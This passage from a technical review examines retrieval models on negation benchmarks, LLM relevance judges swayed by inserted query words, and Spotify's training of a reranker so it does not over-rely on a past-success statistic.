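Reading the query and passage together clearly helps. Dense retrievers have to fit a whole passage into one vector without information about which detail a query will ask for, and all but one of them scored below chance. But model type explains only part of the difference in scores. GritLM scored 39.0%, while another dense retriever built on a Mistral model of the same size scored 19.7%. The Jina reranker, with 278 million parameters, did twice as well as RankLlama, with 7 billion. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina's training data contained more or better examples of negation, but Jina has not published those data. The strongest model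 in the table, o3-mini, is an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

Newer dense retrievers still respond weakly to a reversed claim. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in a document, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited versions. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a recent Jina retriever in 56%, compared with 84% for BM25.

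BM25 only counts words, however, so it can't have detected the contradiction. A more likely reason is that the edits often removed words that matched the query. The queries are also about a topic and don't favour either claim, and the benchmark counts both versions as useful evidence, so a retriever that scored them equally would not be wrong. Still, the near-even split suggests that the dense retrievers' scores depend little on which claim a document makes. Testing whether a retriever picks the right document requires queries like those in NevIR, where the claim decides which document is relevant.

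### What fine-tuning on negation teaches

Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned one model of each of four types on NevIR's 948 training pairs. Paired accuracy rose to around 50% for the dense retriever and the late-interaction model, and to roughly 75% for the cross-encoder MonoT5-base and for Mistral-7B, which ranked the passages as a list. These large gains from little data could mean that the models had learned either to use negation or patterns peculiar to NevIR.

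The researchers tested the same models on ExcluIR, where the negation is in the query, as in a request for flowers, other than tulips, that grow in the Netherlands. Training on either NevIR or ExcluIR improved only MonoT5-base on the other benchmark. The other three models improved on a benchmark only after training on examples from it, so fine-tuning seems to have taught them something narrower than negation.

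Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute the cross-encoder's success to its size and to its reading the query and passage together. Size can't be the reason, because the cross-encoder, MonoT5-base, has 223 million parameters, while the Mistral model, which did not transfer what it learned, has 7 billion. Mistral also read the query and passages together. With only one model of each type, the difference could come from MonoT5-base's earlier training or from the fine-tuning settings. Every model got its best or nearly its best results on both benchmarks when trained on both at once, so the models could learn both kinds of negation when the examples covered them.

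The gains could also come with worse results on ordinary search. The researchers measured this on MS MARCO with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage across queries. A first relevant passage in second place counts as 0.5, for example, and one below tenth place counts as 0 in this test. They compared two ways of choosing when to stop training, one based on the NevIR score alone and the other on the average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores.

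| Model | Basis for stopping | NevIR paired accuracy | MS MARCO MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | NevIR only | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Dense retriever | Both | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| MonoT5-base | NevIR only | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| MonoT5-base | Both | 71.6% | 0.30 |

With the first stopping rule, the dense retriever became almost useless for ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that it no longer matched exact terms reliably. Given a query about one well-known person, it favoured passages about others. The two passages in each NevIR pair contain nearly the same words, so matching words never helps to choose between them, and nothing in the training preserved that skill. Ordinary search depends on word matching, so it is more than a shortcut there. The second stopping rule avoided most of the damage and kept nearly all of the gain on negation.

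Mistral's ordinary ranking stayed stable throughout, but the researchers could test it on only 87 queries, and it reordered only the top 30 passages.

### A correct preference far down the list

Ranking the right passage above its near-copy is of little use if both appear far down the results. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both the relative order of the two passages and their positions in the same lists. For each NevIR query, they combined the results of three search methods into a fixed pool of up to 300 passages, which every ranker used. The starting point was a weighted average of the three methods' scores, which the table calls the fixed average.

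After training only on the NevIR pairs, one ranker placed the right passage above its near-copy for 56.6% of queries, up from 52.3%. But the right passage's average position fell from 4th to 92nd.

| Ranker | Right passage above near-copy | Paired accuracy | MRR of right passage | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average | 52.3% | 10.8% | 0.576 | 4.0 |
| Decision trees, trained on pairs | 56.6% | 21.2% | 0.306 | 92.3 |
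| Decision trees, trained on pairs and other passages | 54.5% | 15.0% | 0.586 | 3.6 |
| BGE cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% | 0.740 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% | 0.751 | 3.1 |

The fixed average shows why paired accuracy is useful. Its accuracy on single queries was 52.3%, so if its results on the two queries in a pair were independent, it would have got both right about 27% of the time. It got both right only 10.8% of the time, so it must often have ranked the same passage first for both.

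The ranker trained on pairs is a set of decision trees, not a language model. It uses 38 numbers, such as the scores from the three search methods and measures of word matching, and never reads the text. Its training loss covered only the two passages in each pair, so, like a reward model trained on pairs, it learned only from the differences between them. Nothing in that loss rewarded it for keeping either passage above the hundreds of others. When Bian and colleagues added eight other passages per query to the training data and marked them as less relevant, the right passage returned to the top of the list, but part of the gain in preference disappeared. They changed the labels and their weights at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped.

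The two language-model rerankers improved both outcomes, but the comparison is uneven. Neither was trained on the NevIR pairs in this study, although both may have seen the public benchmark earlier. They also reordered only the top 20 passages of the fixed average, so a passage in that group could not fall to 92nd place. Their results can't show whether training a language model on pairs alone would lower the right passage's rank. The MS MARCO results for MonoT5-base suggest that it could.

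Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4 for how well it satisfied the conditions in the query. When it gave the two passages different grades, it put the right one first 92% of the time. But it gave them the same grade for 27% of the queries. The fixed average then decided the order, and it was right about half the time. In most of these ties, both passages got a 4, the grade for explicitly satisfying every condition.

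Bian and colleagues treat these double 4s as missed distinctions, but some may be fair judgments. When people reviewed 76 of the development queries, they judged the two passages equally good for 19 of them (25%). The sample is small and comes from a different part of the benchmark, but it suggests that NevIR's official answers are not always as clear-cut as a human score of 100% implies.

### Language models that judge relevance

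Developers increasingly use language models to label passages for relevance when evaluating and training search systems. Alaofi and colleagues compared labels from nine language models with those of NIST's judges. Several of the larger models agreed with the judges about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. But most labelled more passages relevant than the judges did. With a short prompt, GPT-4 accepted 53% of passages and Command-R+ 84%, compared with 33% for the judges. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, while those it correctly rejected contained 69%.

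To test whether the query's words caused the errors, the researchers created passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. All of these should get a 0. With the short prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them a 3, the grade for a passage devoted to the query that contains the exact answer. It made fewer of these errors when the query's words were inserted separately, or when the prompt asked for an explanation or broke the judgment into steps. GPT-4o made few errors on the random passages. Every model had more difficulty with real passages that it and the judges had both graded 0 once the query was inserted, although GPT-4 mostly raised these only to a 1.

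Adding a sentence that claimed the passage contained the exact answer misled the models less than adding the query's own words. All the larger models except Command-R+ gave random passages with this claim a 0 every time. Matching words therefore misled these models more than a passage's claims about itself.

Inserting a query into a passage adds both the query's words and a hint of its meaning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the two by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives. Another said only that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appeared together as an example of word grouping. The third version was the query itself.

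The four open models that Yu and colleagues tested reacted differently. Gemma-3-4B graded the sentence about word grouping about the same as the real answer, and it gave most passages a 3 when they began with the query. Qwen3-8B mostly gave the sentence about word grouping a 0. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B were also fairly robust to the query itself. These are small models, and the study used only one type of prompt, so the results are better evidence of how widely models vary than of how the best current judges would do.

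Yu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely giving a 3 to passages with the real answer. But those passages were mostly irrelevant text, and an answer hidden among other material gets a 2 on the NIST scale, so only the grades of 1 were clearly too low.

High agreement with human judges did not guarantee that a model would resist inserted words. Across the models and prompts that Alaofi and colleagues tested, those with better agreement tended to make fewer errors on passages with inserted queries, but the correlation was −0.68 and there were many exceptions, including GPT-4 with the short prompt. Ordinary test passages rarely separate matching words from useful content as sharply as random text does, so a model can do well on them while relying partly on matching words.

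The errors could be especially harmful in training data. Search systems often retrieve irrelevant passages because they contain the query's words, and those are the passages a judge is most likely to label wrongly. A ranker trained on these labels would learn to score passages higher for containing the query's words, whether it used the contrastive loss or the yes/no loss. Neither study trained a ranker this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. Human labels would not remove the risk entirely, because earlier research cited by Alaofi and colleagues found that matching words also influence people's relevance judgments.

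## Evidence from a deployed search system

In many of the experiments so far, researchers planted a cue or edited documents so that the cue no longer matched the right answer. A field study can instead examine a cue that a company already relies on and measure the effect on real users. Petrov, Schüldt and colleagues (2026) did this for Spotify's search in *Robust Fusion of Semantic and Behavioural Signals for LLM Reranking*. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker whose prompt included a statistic on how often past searchers had succeeded with each result.

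### Past success as evidence

The reranker takes in the query, the user's country and recent listening, and details of one candidate, such as its title and creator, and outputs "Y" or "N". The training data came from one million search sessions with about 517 candidates each. A candidate was labeled "Y" if the user later streamed it, followed it or added it to a library. Sessions averaged 1.3 candidates with a "Y" label.

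The statistic is the share of past searches with the same query, in the same country, that ended in success with the same item. The prompt gives it as one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and omits it when unknown. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) is a precedent for writing a ranking score into a reranker's text, and reports that adding BM25 scores helped every reranker tested.

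For common searches, past success is good evidence of relevance. People often type only part of a name. *Developing Evaluation Metrics for Instant Search Using Mixed Methods* (Chandar, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2019) found that users in a 2018 sample of music searches typed about six characters on average before they clicked or cleared the search box. Six characters can match many songs, and earlier searchers' choices show which one people usually want. *Long or Short or Both?* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a paper on product search at Walmart, calls customers "the ultimate authorities" on whether a product is relevant to a query.

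Rare searches are different. In Spotify's test data, 34.7% of the queries never occurred in the training sessions, and the median query occurred three times. With so few searches, a success rate is unreliable, since one success in one search gives 100%. Walmart's system reduces this problem by adding constants to the counts:

$$\frac{\text{purchases} + a}{\text{views} + a + b}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, one purchase in one view gives 18%, and 400 purchases in 1,000 views give 40%. But the formula can't make up for missing data, so for a new song or an unusual query, the reranker has to rely on the text and the user's tastes.

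The statistic becomes a shortcut if the model can predict most training labels from it and therefore learns less about everything else, as happens with other strong cues. *Representation Curriculum* (Ebrahimzadeh, Baharlouei and Bagherjeiran, 2026), a study from eBay, points out that items build up a history only when the system shows them. A ranker that relies on history therefore keeps favouring established items, which can reinforce its reliance on history.

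### How much of the loss is a shortcut

Petrov and colleagues measured ranking quality with NDCG@7, which gives credit for successful results among the first seven, and more credit the higher they rank. A perfect order scores 1. If a search has only one successful result, the score is 1 when that result is first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.33 when it is seventh and 0 when it is lower.

On 10,000 sessions from a different period, ranking by the statistic alone scored 0.494. Two rankers that used only the query and the candidates' descriptions scored about 0.10. A reranker trained without the statistic scored 0.550, and one that always had it during training scored 0.618. When the researchers removed the statistic from the second reranker's prompts, its score fell to 0.526, below that of the reranker trained without it.

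Any model that uses good evidence should do worse without it, so most of the fall from 0.618 to 0.526 does not indicate a shortcut. The score of 0.550 is roughly what the rest of the prompt can support. Only the further drop of 0.024, from 0.550 to 0.526, suggests that the model had learned less from the other information.

Part of that may have another cause. In ordinary training, the statistic is probably missing mostly for query-item pairs that few people have tried, so the model may have learned to treat a missing value as a bad sign. Removing the statistic from all 500 or so candidates would then mislead the model about well-known hits, and the score may overstate the damage to its ability to use the text.

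The score of 0.550 isn't a pure measure of understanding either. Petrov and colleagues describe performance without the statistic as "semantic generalisation", but the prompt still included each item's popularity and an identifier that drew on data about how people use the service. A model could do fairly well by putting the most popular match first. The test therefore measures how much the model depends on one statistic when other cues from user behaviour are still available.

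### Training with and without the statistic

The researchers' remedy is to train on every example in two forms. Let $x^+$ be the prompt with the statistic, $x^-$ the same prompt without it, and $y$ the correct label. The loss is

$$\alpha\,\big[-\log p(y \mid x^+)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log p(y \mid x^-)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the version with the statistic. The model can lower the other part of the loss only by using the rest of the prompt. This makes training more expensive, but the finished reranker costs no more to run.

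| Weight $\alpha$ on prompts with the statistic | NDCG@7, ordinary prompt | NDCG@7, statistic removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never in training) | 0.549 | 0.550 |
| 0.25 | 0.618 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| 0.75 | 0.616 | 0.539 |
| 1 (always in training) | 0.618 | 0.526 |

With equal weights, the model kept the full benefit of the statistic. Without the statistic it scored 0.547, which is not significantly different from 0.550. The scores in the last column never rise as $\alpha$ increases, which is fairly convincing evidence that constant exposure to the statistic made the model depend on it.

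The lead on ordinary prompts, 0.622 against 0.618, is less certain. It is statistically significant across search sessions, but the test doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. The scores for weights of 0.25 and 0.75 differ from the best score by about as much as the lead.

Related methods have worked in other systems. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues trained a film recommender in stages, first on descriptions of the films and then with past ratings added, with a penalty for changing what the model had already learned. They measured how often a model ranked a film that a user liked above one the user didn't like. Removing the rating history lowered an ordinary model's score from 0.678 to 0.580, but it lowered the score of the model trained in stages only from 0.664 to 0.661.

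In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, Yang and Zhang (2026) randomly removed all the images or all the text from a customer's history during training. In a test where 95% of items lacked such data, their models kept 61% of their accuracy, compared with 22% for models trained the usual way.

### Why the live test could not separate the two versions

Spotify then tested three versions of the reranker on live searches, including a control that had never used the statistic. Compared with the control, the version with paired training raised search success by 2.05%, and the version that always had the statistic in training raised it by 2.33%. Both gains were significant, which confirms that the statistic helps real users. The difference between the two gains was not significant, and the version with paired training had scored higher offline.

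The live test was poorly suited to detecting that difference. Both versions received the statistic whenever it was available, so the live test is most comparable to the offline test on ordinary prompts, where paired training led by only 0.6%. Its 4.0% lead came from prompts with the statistic removed everywhere, which doesn't happen in normal use.

The version that always had the statistic in training gained 12.6% offline and 2.33% live. As a rough estimate, the same ratio would turn an offline lead of 0.6% into a live lead of about 0.1%. But the error ranges of the two live gains overlapped even at one standard error, so if the ranges were equally wide, the standard error was at least 0.14 points, and a difference of 0.1 would be too small to detect reliably. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that small differences are a common problem in industry,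 where companies keep changes small to limit risk.

An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a live test at Walmart, Liu and colleagues replaced two years of customer history with one month. The overall share of searches that led to customer engagement fell by a statistically insignificant 0.28%. But it fell by 0.63% for food, where habits are stable, and rose by 3.79% for electronics, toys and seasonal goods. Both changes were significant at the 10% level the researchers used. Paired training could likewise help with rare searches and hurt with common ones while leaving the average almost unchanged.

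### Breaking the results down by frequency

To look for such a pattern, Petrov and colleagues grouped the live searches by how often the displayed items had appeared in the training data.

| Most frequent item displayed | Paired training compared with always having the statistic |
|---|---|
| Never in the training data | +0.75% |
| 1–500 occurrences | −0.34% |
| More than 500 occurrences | −2.91% |

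They expected this pattern but call it only suggestive, because the test was too small for such a breakdown. The gain of 0.75% is about one standard error from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. Comparing several groups also raises the risk of a false finding. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) develops statistical methods to control this risk.

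A larger test wouldn't fix the problem with how searches are grouped. The groups depend on which items appear, and the reranker under test helps choose those items. Suppose two rerankers succeed on exactly the same searches. With the first, 100 searches show only new items, and 60 of them succeed. The second also shows a familiar item in seventh place in ten of the 40 that fail. Those ten move to another group, so the success rate for searches with only new items rises from 60% to 67%, although no user is better off. The success rate of the group they join falls. Regrouping like this could produce the pattern in the table without any real difference in success.

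For a similar reason, *Inform Product Change through Experimentation with Data-Driven Behavioral Segmentation* (Zhao, He and Chen, 2022) recommends defining user groups from data collected before an experiment. Spotify could likewise group searches by how common each query was before the test. Walmart's product categories avoid the problem because they depend on the query, not on the results.

The offline breakdown by query frequency also avoids it. For queries that occurred up to 500 times in training, paired training led by 0.44 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.75. But these queries made up 97.8% of the test sessions, so this result mostly repeats the overall lead. The lead appeared to reverse for more common queries, but that difference is based on 220 sessions and is not significant.

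Even the queries that never occurred in training don't isolate searches without history, because many of them were most likely new to the sample of one million sessions but not to Spotify. On these queries, paired training improved NDCG@7 by about 0.061 over the control, and always using the statistic improved it by 0.055. Both gains are close to the overall gains, which would be hard to explain if the statistic had been missing.

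A live test at eBay gives somewhat better evidence that reducing reliance on history can help new items. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues hid one strong historical feature during the first stage of training, then ran the ranker for about two weeks. Overall business results were neutral, but recent listings without past purchases appeared 0.50% more often, and listings from new sellers became more likely to sell quickly. However, items with very large sales histories also gained exposure, while moderately established items lost it. The researchers warn against relying on the results for any single small group.

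### Successful use and relevance

Real users' behaviour can show whether a change matters outside the laboratory, but successful use is only a proxy for relevance. Chandar and colleagues developed an earlier version of Spotify's success measure from 14 interviews and a large set of search logs. They found that people search to listen, organise, share or check a fact, and that checking a fact leaves no clear sign of success. Users also cared about effort, which the measure doesn't include. A search counts as successful even if the person wanted a live recording and settled for the studio version. About 80–85% of clicks went to the top result, so an item's success may depend on its position as well as its relevance.

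The same weakness affects training labels, especially for rare searches. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, trained rerankers for the Chinese search engine Baidu on either clicks or relevance labels from a language model, then compared their rankings with human grades. On frequent queries, the model trained on clicks did slightly better, with an NDCG@10 of 0.627 against 0.620. On rare queries, it scored 0.571, while the model trained on the language model's labels scored 0.621. If this also holds for music, user behaviour is a poorer guide to relevance on the searches where Spotify's reranker most needs to work without the statistic.

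Removing the statistic completely is also a stress test, not a simulation of everyday use, where a statistic can be present but out of date. In December 2023, a Walmart ranker with two years of customer history ranked many party supplies for 2023 above those for 2024 for the query "new year's eve". Paired training may do little about such errors, because it prepares a model for prompts without the statistic but still rewards it for relying on the statistic whenever it appears. Petrov and colleagues propose testing noisy and outdated values next.
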